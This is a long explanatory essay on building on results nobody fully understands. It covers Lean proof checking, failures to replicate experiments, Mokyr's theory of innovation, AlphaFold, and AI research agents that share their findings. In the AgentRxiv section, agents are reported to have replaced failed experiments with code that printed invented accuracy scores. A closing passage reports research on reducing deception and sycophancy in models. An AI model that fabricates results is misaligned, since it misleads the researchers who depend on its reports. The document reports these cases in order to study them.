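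Number theorists had good reason to want Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture to be correct. Vesselin Dimitrov had shown how a correct proof might yield many other results, including a new proof of Fermat's last theorem, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*. But most experts who looked into the papers could not follow them, and in 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that one crucial passage was faulty, as Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* recounts. A journal edited in Kyoto still published the proof in 2021. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory flawed, and that hardly any expert still wants to discuss it. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, finds fault with both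 sides and says he has supplied a part that Mochizuki's theory needs.

Two groups are trying to put the theory into Lean. Project LANA, at Japan's ZEN University, concentrates on the disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. In their July 2026 report, summarised in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), its members suspend judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture. They can't tell whether the step contains a real gap or whether they don't yet understand it well enough. Mochizuki leads the other effort. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he divides it into five stages and says that it is in the early, "skeletal" part of the first and that the code is not ready for release. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it that others can't misread.

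Hardly anyone had read the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet people built on it. The difference seems to be that competent readers generally agreed about the parts of the classification they checked, whereas competent readers of Mochizuki's proof disagreed about a step that the rest of the proof depends on. Formal verification could settle the disagreement, but somebody first has to write out that step in enough detail to formalise it.

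### How Lean checks a proof

Lean works in several stages. The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, taken from *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), illustrates them.

1. The author defines the terms. A number n is odd if there is a number k such that n = 2k + 1.
2. The author states the theorem in the formal language: if n is odd, then n × n is odd.
3. The author, human or machine, writes a proof. Here (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which has the required form, with 2k² + 2k in place of k.
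4. A large program called the elaborator expands the proof, including its shortcuts, into tiny steps in a minimal language.
5. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and rules of logic. If a single step fails, it rejects the proof.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know the business to see whether the accounts add up. The alternative is human review, and the article reports that twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and could say only that they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to verify the proof by machine and finished it in 2014.

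People no longer have to trust the author or one another, which was Hardwig's worry. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that people can solve small pieces of a problem separately and reassemble them with confidence that each piece is correct. They may not need to understand the whole. Johan Commelin's team verified a difficult proof by Scholze and simplified it "without fully understanding the proof", according to slides from Lean (2026). This case matters here because simplifying a proof goes beyond using its conclusion.

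The guarantee depends on the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* says that one such bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, in the summer of 2026. The main protection is to run the same proof through several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written kernels in different languages, and that these kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

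Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. A hard test of those questions came eight days later, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. By his own account in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he published it before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

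The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions within a day:

- Is the formal statement right? Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
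- Could it exploit a flaw in Lean? Several kernels accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a log of his own checks, Sutherland (2026) adds that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. There is little reason left to doubt that the hypothesis is true, but the two communities still look forward to an explanation of the proof's new ideas.

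### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what people think it means. Suppose someone formalizing the theorem about odd numbers mistypes the definition, so that a number counts as odd only if it equals both 2k + 1 and 2k. No number does, so every claim about all odd numbers is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof that their squares are even.

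Subtler versions of this happen in practice. Tao reports that the original wording of Erdős problem 728 allowed unwanted "trivial" solutions, so a correct proof could have failed to answer the intended question. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of Buzzard's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

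Long chains suffer from this less than one might expect. If the statement of C is right and the kernel accepts the whole chain from the axioms to C, then C follows even if A and B do not mean what their names suggest, because a misnamed lemma is still a true statement. People therefore have to read only the last statement and the definitions it uses. The risk returns when somebody applies B elsewhere and assumes it means what its name suggests.

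Reuse can also fail because a checked result is too narrow. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, an online essay, describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that the program Claude Code had formalised. The natural lemma for one step was that two quantities, X and Y, are equal. The program proved only that Y is zero whenever X is zero, which was enough for the theorem but of little use for anything else. It also invented new names for objects that the library already contained. The kernel accepted all of this, but a mathematician who wanted the general lemma would have had to start again.

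A formal proof also doesn't show that a theorem matters. Lean would accept a proof of yet another variation on a known identity as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so researchers still need another way to decide which correct results deserve attention.

### The speed of formalisation by mid-2026

Until recently, the main drawback of formal verification was the labour. Hales's project took eleven years. A number-theory project run from the University of California, Los Angeles, aims to put numerical estimates about prime numbers into Lean, so that mathematicians can update the whole network of estimates when one improves. In a post of 21 June 2026, relayed in the same online essay, Tao wrote that volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean used to need weeks to claim and finish a task. In the few weeks before his post, he reported, AI had completed almost every task within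 hours.

Those tasks involved known mathematics. The AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and contained redundant code, and reading and organising them had become the bottleneck.

Larger projects followed. In August Claude formalised Fermat's last theorem in eleven days, and Anthropic says people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The company AxiomMath says its agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into checked Lean code (UA.News, *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*). The Stacks Project's 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, roughly 2,000 per page.

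Individual mathematicians can now do this too. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ernest Ryu was still checking ChatGPT's faulty proofs himself in October 2025, and he needed about 12 hours over three days to reach even a simplified version of his theorem. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with only a subscription to a leading AI model. A shortage of checking is therefore no longer a strong reason to expect AI-driven mathematics to stall.

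### Fields without a proof checker

Experimental science has no equivalent of a formal proof, which contains everything its conclusion depends on. A laboratory result depends on reagents, instruments and small habits of the people who did the work, and a paper mentions only some of these. Repeating the experiment can cost as much as the original, and even then it can only show that the result is probably right or probably wrong.

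The record of such checks is poor. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had found a statistically significant effect, compared with only 36 per cent of the repetitions. A similar project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. After eight years it had completed 50 experiments, partly because no paper described its experiments fully enough to repeat them without asking the authors. A failed repetition does not prove the original wrong, since the conditions may have differed in a way that matters.

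Suppose, again as an illustration with independent errors, that half of a field's published findings are true. The chance that all five findings in a chain are true is then only 3 per cent. Now suppose researchers repeat each finding once before anyone uses it, with an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true effect and a 5 per cent chance of confirming a false one. About 94 per cent of the findings that pass are true, and the chance that all five in a chain are true rises to 74 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the field has to do every experiment twice and discards a fifth of its true findings.

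Even a known error can persist. Biologists have known since the 1960s that many laboratory cell cultures are mislabelled, often because fast-growing cancer cells have taken them over. In 2017 Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman counted 32,755 papers that used misidentified cells, and estimated that half a million others cited them. A cheap genetic test would have caught many of these mistakes. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that after a finding failed to replicate, only 12 per cent of later citations mentioned the failure.

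An AI system could help with this last problem by tracking what each result depends on. If a finding failed, the system could flag everything that relied on it within minutes, which no person could do across half a million papers. But a person or a robot would first have to repeat the experiment to discover the failure, and nobody has repeated the experiments behind most published findings.

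## Whether techniques keep improving when nobody knows why they work

A technique can pass every check without anyone knowing how to improve it. The railway's engineers could confirm that C reduces delays and still not know how to reduce them further. People were in this position for most of history. They brewed beer, bred animals and made steel long before anyone could explain why their methods worked. Economic historians and researchers who study cultural evolution draw different lessons from this history.

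### Narrow and wide epistemic bases

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, divides useful knowledge into prescriptive knowledge, which consists of recipes for doing things, and propositional knowledge, which describes nature. Propositional knowledge includes ordinary facts, such as the direction of the trade winds, as well as scientific laws. In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, Mokyr (2002) defines the epistemic base of a technique as the propositional knowledge that supports it. The base is wide if people know a lot about how and why the technique works. It is narrowest when they know only that the technique works, which Mokyr calls a "singleton technique".

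Mokyr (1999), in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that efforts to improve a technique soon bring diminishing returns when people know little about why it works. This differs from the fishing-out effect, in which the easy discoveries run out, because a better explanation can start the improvements again. Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth*, gives the reason. Trial and error can produce an invention, but most of the economic benefit comes from the long series of small improvements that follow. People who know why a device works can find its faults, adapt it to new uses, and waste less effort on changes that will not work.

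The inventions of the fifteenth century fit this pattern. The printing press, the three-masted ship and cast iron settled into standard designs, and improvement slowed sharply. Mokyr thinks the Industrial Revolution could have ended the same way, with cotton mills, cheap wrought iron and inefficient steam engines. Instead, practical and explanatory knowledge began to advance each other. Steam engines led physicists to the laws of thermodynamics and better microscopes made bacteriology possible, and the new science then improved the techniques.

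Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. In its announcement, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) said that innovations can keep following one another only if we know that something works and also have "scientific explanations for why". According to the background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize, 2025), incomes in England and Sweden hardly grew between the early fourteenth century and 1700, despite several important inventions, but have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year over the past two centuries.

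### Vaccination and steel

In 1796 Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease, and then showed that the boy resisted smallpox. Vaccination spread around the world within a few years. Yet Mokyr points out that no vaccine against any other disease followed until scientists had germ theory. Smallpox also kept flaring up during the nineteenth century, partly because people used the vaccine wrongly. Jenner mistakenly believed that one vaccination protected for life.

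Louis Pasteur developed his vaccines against chicken cholera, anthrax and rabies between 1879 and 1885, more than eighty years after Jenner's vaccine. Once Pasteur knew which microbe caused a disease, he could look for ways to weaken that microbe. He wrongly thought that a first infection produced immunity by using up some nutrient the microbe needed, but in Mokyr's account an epistemic base can be useful without being true.

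The development of new vaccines therefore stalled, but people kept using Jenner's smallpox vaccine. His technique, which he knew worked but could not explain, was the basis of the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980.

Steel shows more clearly what an explanation adds. Steel is iron with a small amount of carbon, and smiths made it for thousands of years without knowing this. In 1786 three French scientists showed that the carbon is what makes it steel. Their paper had no immediate use, and Mokyr quotes a historian who says that only people who already knew how to make steel could have understood it. Mokyr replies that the industry could hardly have advanced without this knowledge, even though the advance took decades.

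In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could make steel by blowing air through molten pig iron, so that oxygen burned off the carbon. Crawford (2019), quoting a history of steel, notes that Bessemer relied on explicit knowledge of chemistry. Pig iron contains about 4 per cent carbon, and the process usually had to bring this below 1 per cent.

Companies that licensed Bessemer's process produced brittle metal. Bessemer had happened to use iron with little phosphorus, which his process could not remove. Chemical analysis revealed the cause, but most European ores remained unusable for another twenty years. Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a court clerk who had studied chemistry at evening classes, reasoned that burnt phosphorus forms an acid, so an alkaline furnace lining should absorb it. He and his cousin Percy Gilchrist had the process working by 1879. The railway's engineers face the same kind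 of problem when B fails for freight trains. Thomas solved his because he knew why the process failed, and he tried only a few of the many possible linings.

### How far the history supports Mokyr

Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas*, an essay that sides with him, reports that many historians of science attribute the steam engine and other key inventions of the period to tinkering. Mokyr concedes much of this. He accepts that the mechanical inventions needed little formal science and that scholars have struggled to link the main breakthroughs to the scientific discoveries of their time.

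Mokyr answers that an epistemic base contains more than theories. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder sizes that a steam pump needed for different jobs, and engineers used such tables long before thermodynamics. In the 1750s John Smeaton tested water wheels by systematically varying their design. Wheels turned by water falling from above captured about two-thirds of the water's power, while wheels pushed by the stream from below captured about one-third. Mokyr describes Smeaton as asking "how much" and under which conditions, without bothering much about why. The results led Smeaton to a better design that worked at most sites.

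This answer makes Mokyr's argument harder to test. If tables of measurements count as part of a technique's base, almost any technique that improved will have had a fairly wide one, and nobody has measured the width of these bases independently. Trade, institutions and energy supplies also changed in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show that explanations caused the improvement.

Mokyr's broad definition of useful knowledge includes whatever is in people's minds or in storage devices from which someone can retrieve it. A machine's catalogue of a million measured materials would therefore qualify even if nobody had read it, provided that researchers could search it. But Mokyr's history, like the estimates of φ, comes from a time when only people did research, so it can't show whether techniques would keep improving if only a machine knew why they worked.

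### Faster wheels and flat test scores

Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way traditions change as people copy one another, argue that tools can improve without anyone understanding why they work. People copy the versions that work best, make small changes and keep the successful ones. Over many generations, this could produce an excellent kayak.

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the idea in an experiment published in 2019. Participants tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Its speed depended on two things: placing the weights close to the hub made the wheel easier to turn, and placing them unevenly, so that gravity helped to turn it, gave it a faster start.

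The participants formed 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the participants looked at pictures of different wheels and predicted which would be faster, to test whether they understood the two causes.

Average wheel speed rose by roughly 20% from the first person in a chain to the fifth, but scores on the test of understanding what makes a wheel fast stayed flat.

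In another 14 chains, each person could also write down a theory for the next person. These wheels did not improve any faster. Most theories mentioned only one of the two causes, and people who inherited such a theory understood that cause better, understood the other one worse, and tried a narrower range of arrangements.

François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They argue that people reason about a device while handling it, even if they can't put the reasoning into words, so a flat score on one test does not show that participants improved the wheel without understanding it. The participants also came to the laboratory with lifelong experience of wheels, weights and slopes. It is therefore safer to conclude that they improved the wheels without an explicit, correct theory than that they did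 so without any understanding.

The task was also unusually easy to improve at without a theory. Each attempt took about a minute or less and gave an exact speed, and only four weights could move. Small changes to a design usually lead to a local optimum, a version that no further small change improves, even though a very different version might be far better. For example, no series of small improvements to a sail produces a steam engine. The experiment offered only one kind of wheel, so the participants could not have discovered a better kind.

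### Manioc and the missing instructions

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a more demanding example in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter manioc, a root crop from South America, contains compounds that release cyanide. Among the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

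Henrich asks what would happen if a woman tried to save time by working out which steps were necessary. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so the other steps would seem unnecessary. Her family would seem healthy for years before the remaining cyanide caused goitre or nerve damage, and she would have little reason to connect the illness with the skipped steps. Copying the whole procedure is safer than deciding from such poor evidence which steps to drop.

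Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa, but not the full Amazonian procedure for processing it. Centuries later, chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

The case shows that a tradition can contain an effective method that none of its users could fully justify, but it is weaker evidence against Mokyr. The procedure may have taken a very long time to develop, and the African farmers who received cassava without an explanation could not tell what was missing. Chemistry eventually helped, because Howard Bradbury and his colleagues in Australia knew that an enzyme in the root releases the cyanide as a gas when the flour is wet. They showed that families could remove most of the remaining cyanide by mixing the flour with water and spreading it in a thin layer for a few hours.

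### Anaesthetics, lithium and metformin

Modern medicine also uses techniques that nobody fully understands. William Morton publicly demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic in Boston in 1846, and scientists still do not fully agree on how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that anaesthetics are more powerful the more easily they dissolve in oil. For most of the next century, researchers took this to mean that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics could act directly on a protein, and most research now concentrates on proteins in nerve cells.

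Anaesthesia nevertheless became much safer. Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues combined studies from around the world in 2012 and found that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone had fallen from 357 per million operations before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Doctors achieved this without knowing how the drugs affect consciousness, by watching patients more closely, using better equipment and training for longer. Chemists knew that adding fluorine would make an anaesthetic less likely to catch fire, so they designed halothane, which entered use in 1956. These improvements drew on extensive knowledge of chemistry, breathing and circulation.

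Lithium is a less encouraging example. It works, but as Mokyr would expect, it has led to few other techniques. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that it calmed patients with mania. He tried it after seeing that it made guinea pigs lethargic, which may have been a sign of poisoning. Lithium remains one of the best treatments for bipolar disorder, though its mechanism is still in dispute. Doctors have learned to use it more safely, mainly by measuring its level in the blood. But nobody has used knowledge of what it does to design a clearly better drug, and the main alternatives began as treatments for epilepsy or schizophrenia.

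Metformin, the diabetes drug that Carter uses as an example, had a close chemical relative called phenformin. Both lowered blood sugar, but phenformin was far more likely to cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid, which doctors could not have predicted from its effect on blood sugar. Many countries withdrew phenformin in the 1970s. Metformin reached American patients in 1995, almost four decades after French ones, partly because regulators worried that it might carry the same risk. Trials had shown that each drug worked, but it was hard to judge how far the experience with one applied to the other without knowing how they worked.

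### AlphaFold as a foundation

AlphaFold is the best available test of whether researchers can build on an opaque system because, unlike any of these drugs, it is an input to thousands of later research projects. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its amino acids. Google DeepMind trained the second version on structures that biologists had measured over half a century, and has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. No one can explain in detail why the network predicts a particular shape for a particular protein, and no one could examine all 200 million predictions.

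Some of AlphaFold's effects are measurable. Crystallographers often need either a similar known structure or an additional experiment to work out a structure from X-ray data. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) tried to solve 215 recent structures that had required the additional experiment, using AlphaFold's predictions instead. An automatic procedure succeeded for 87 per cent. Other biologists used the predictions to model more than 90 per cent of the scaffold of the human nuclear pore, a huge structure that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus.

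AlphaFold doesn't seem to have reduced experimental work on protein structures. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, reported that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures, and that these were more likely to be unlike any known structure. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, has publicised this figure, and the more productive laboratories may have adopted the system first, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference. Still, if opaque predictions were stalling structural biology, one would expect AlphaFold users to submit fewer new structures.

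Other programs also use AlphaFold's predictions. Inigo Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues (2023) used a program to group the proteins in the AlphaFold database by shape. It found about 2.3 million groups, 31 per cent of which had no known function or relation to described proteins. In 2022 researchers at Meta and their colleagues used AlphaFold to predict 12 million structures, then trained another network on them to do the reverse, proposing a sequence for a given shape. It performed considerably better than a network trained on experimental structures alone, even though nobody had examined almost all of the 12 million predictions.

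In 2024 Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data from 102 crystals. Many matched closely. But even where AlphaFold was most confident, its errors were about twice as large as those of experimental structures, and about a tenth of these high-confidence predictions had errors serious enough to make them useless for detailed work such as drug design. The researchers recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

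AlphaFold is also poor at predicting the effects of mutations. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave it proteins with mutations that experiments had shown to prevent proper folding, and it predicted the normal folded shape. This fits how AlphaFold works, since it compares a protein with hundreds of related sequences from other species, and changing one amino acid barely alters the comparison. For proteins that switch between two shapes, it usually predicts only one.

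Some failures that involve AlphaFold come mainly from the methods used with it. Felix Wong and colleagues (2022) used its structures of bacterial proteins to predict which antibiotics would bind to them, and the predictions were no better than chance. Predictions from experimental structures of some of the proteins were just as poor, so the main problem was the binding calculation. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues searched for molecules that bind to two human receptors, and they found them about as often with AlphaFold's structures as with experimental ones.

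AlphaFold is a better foundation for further work than its opacity would suggest, for three reasons. It gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so researchers have some warning of where not to rely on it. They can measure a structure independently when the details matter. And although the network's calculations are obscure, people understand what a protein structure is and roughly what information the system uses, so they can anticipate failures like the one with mutations. A method whose outputs and limits were also obscure would be much harder to build on.

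### What faster trial and error can replace

In *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation*, Mokyr (2010) mainly argues that improving a technique is slower and more expensive when nobody knows why it works. He compares research without theory to trying every bottle on the shelf. Knowledge doesn't identify the right bottle, but it leaves fewer shelves to search. AI and robots offer another remedy by testing the options faster.

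An invented example shows when speed is a good substitute for knowledge. A storeroom has 100 shelves with 100 bottles on each. In the easy version, one bottle contains a cure, and in the hard version, the cure is a mixture of the contents of three particular bottles. A person can test one possibility a day and a machine can test 1,000. The table gives the average time to find the cure.

| Search | No theory | Theory leaves 10 shelves | Theory leaves 1 shelf |
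|---|---|---|---|
| One bottle, person | 14 years | 1.4 years | 50 days |
| One bottle, machine | 5 days | half a day | about an hour |
| Three bottles, machine | 228,000 years | 228 years | 81 days |

A machine that tests ingredients quickly can find a single one that works with almost no theory. Speed alone is not enough to find a mixture of three. A theory that rules out nine ingredients in ten makes that search a thousand times shorter, because each of the three choices has a tenth as many options. Knowledge therefore becomes more valuable as the number of interacting parts grows, which agrees with Mokyr's remark that lucky inventions become less likely as problems become more complex.

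The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a wrong mixture reveals nothing. In many real searches, a partly right answer does slightly better than a wrong one, and a machine can improve a long way by building on these small differences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account by David Silver, one of the creators of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In 40 days of playing against itself, the program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. It then dropped some in favour of its own, which leading players now study. Mokyr's fifteenth-century shipbuilders could not have learned this way, by testing millions of ships. But a game of Go also takes few resources, always ends with a clear winner and never changes its rules.

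Fast trials help much less when the measurement is unreliable, because running more of them also produces more errors. Malone cites the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory that reported 355 experiments in 17 days and 41 new materials. In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The automatic analysis had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and a large share of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed.

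When feedback is slow, a technique that nobody understands can get worse without anyone noticing. From 1795 the Royal Navy issued lemon juice to its sailors, and scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes. People thought the acid prevented scurvy, and limes are more acidic than lemons, but their juice contained far less vitamin C. By then, steamships had made voyages so short that hardly anyone noticed the difference until scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875. If the navy's doctors had known the cause of scurvy, they could have tested the juice before the ships sailed.

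Not knowing why a technique works is therefore tolerable when trials are easy to run, when results appear quickly and measure what people care about, and when conditions stay much the same. Anaesthetic dosing, Go and much of software meet most of these requirements. Not knowing is dangerous when harm takes years to appear, as with manioc, or when people move a technique to new conditions, as Bessemer's customers did. AI weakens Mokyr's conclusion for the first kind of work, because trial and error can now keep producing improvements long after people would have given up. His conclusion still holds for the second kind, although the necessary explanation might come from a machine. The Nobel Prize background paper even suggests that AI could strengthen the exchange between practical and explanatory knowledge.

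The railway contains both kinds of work. A program could test a million variations of C every night against last year's passenger traffic and keep the best, without anyone knowing why B holds. But no number of these tests would show much about freight, because the data include no freight trains.

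## Whether AI systems can accumulate knowledge among themselves

Extending C to freight trains requires knowing why B holds. If no person knows, a machine would have to work it out from what other machines have recorded. Before 2025, most research agents worked alone and could not use what earlier agents had learned. Since then, several groups have let agents consult an archive of their own results and measured how the agents used it.

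### Agents that read one another's papers

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built an online archive of papers written by agents. They asked an automated laboratory to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. The laboratory wrote 40 papers one after another. Before each one, it read five papers from the ordinary scientific literature and five of its own.

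GPT-4o mini solved 70.2 per cent of the problems without special prompting and 78.2 per cent with the best method from the AI laboratory's 40 papers. When Schmidgall and Moor removed the laboratory's access to its own earlier papers, accuracy hardly improved after the tenth paper and levelled off between 73 and 74 per cent. With access, the laboratory combined some of its earlier prompting methods and improved others.

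Three laboratories that shared an archive reached 79.8 per cent. They passed 76 per cent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But they wrote 120 papers in total, cost about three times as much, and sometimes repeated one another's experiments. The λ in the research equation accounts for this duplication.

The gap between 73.8 and 78.2 per cent is only 22 problems, and choosing the best of 40 scores on the same test tends to pick a lucky one. However, the laboratory without its own papers also had many chances to get a lucky score, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The best method also raised GPT-4o mini's score on medical exam questions from 74.9 to 81.6 per cent, although the laboratory had not developed the method for those questions.

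A more serious problem is that when a program failed, an agent sometimes replaced the experiment with code that printed a plausible but invented accuracy figure. Schmidgall and Moor had to check the programs and their output by hand before reporting any score. The experiment therefore suggests that agents can use earlier machine results, but not that they can tell real results from invented ones.

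### Longer chains in 2026

Later projects used stronger models and ran on a larger scale. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public program that scores solutions, a leaderboard with solutions that other agents can download, and a forum. From the site's launch in March 2026 to May, agents improved on the best known result for 11 of the 15 problems.

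One problem is to find how many balls of equal size can touch a central ball without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the answer is unknown, and the largest known arrangement had 593 balls. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 that still had slight overlaps. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the official score with a formula that was easier to minimise and shrank the overlaps almost to nothing. It then found that the numbers describing the balls' relative positions were all close to whole numbers, and adjusted them to make the arrangement exact. The organisers later had agents continue from this result. One agent found that the arrangements for 594 to 600 balls shared a core of 496 balls, and the search eventually reached 604.

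KawaiiCorgi did more than use an earlier result as a black box. It found a structure that the first agent had not pointed out and used it to go further, which is much of what people gain from understanding a result. But EinsteinArena has no comparison group of agents without a forum, and it works only because a program can check every submission. The organisers also had to fix that program when they found that its arithmetic was not precise enough.

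In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) let 13 agents work for nearly 12 days with a shared record, where they cited the earlier contributions that each new one built on. The agents had to set the internal values of a new language model by borrowing from 141 existing models, without training the new one. They published 1,703 contributions. Their best method closed 62 per cent of the gap between a random starting point and a trained model of similar size, and it built directly or indirectly on 145 earlier contributions by 15 accounts.

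A program scored the finished method directly, so an error in the chain of 145 results could waste effort but could not make a bad method look good. The agents also checked 95 of the contributions and reported no failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a matched comparison to show that the shared record made discovery more efficient.

For the first five days, the agents concentrated on variations of one approach. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the search was too narrow, so they added displays of neglected directions and told eight of the agents to read them first. Within a day, agents came up with and began trying a kind of edit that became part of the best method.

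*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a research format designed for machine readers, which keeps the failed attempts that ordinary papers leave out. In tests on five open-ended tasks, records of these attempts helped later agents progress faster, but could also make a capable agent less likely to try anything very different from what the records described.

### Findings that depend on earlier findings

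In EinsteinArena and Agora, agents could always see whether a change had improved their score. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested agents without a score. They gave the agents the research questions of three recent papers about neural networks, one of which Chung had co-written, but hid the findings. Six agents worked on each question without internet access, but they could publish papers in an internal archive and read one another's. Du and Chung divided each original paper's findings into 10 to 12 items and counted how many the agents recovered with supporting evidence.

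The agents recovered 62.7 per cent on average. A system from OpenAI recovered 15.4 per cent with the same experiment time, and versions of AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14 and 21 per cent. These systems differ in their models and organisation as well as their archives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing results.

The agents' failures are more informative about accumulation. One question was whether a network that plays a box-pushing game makes plans. The agents were good at finding where the network represented its future moves, but worse at the next step, altering those representations to see whether the plans changed. They never discovered that the network plans both forwards and backwards. On another question, they found nearly all the basic patterns but few of their consequences. Du and Chung conclude that the missed findings often required sustained work that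 built on earlier findings.

Better organisation helped with this. Du and Chung had added regular prompts to reconsider whether the work mattered, and a supervisor agent that discouraged other agents from abandoning their projects. Without these additions, recovery on the box-pushing question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, and it fell most for findings that built on earlier ones.

One of the box-pushing paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details. These ratings suggest that the agents were weak at choosing questions, an ability they would need to accumulate knowledge among themselves, though one person's opinion can't show that the questions were worthless.

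### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent training methods to reduce it. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum.

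For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

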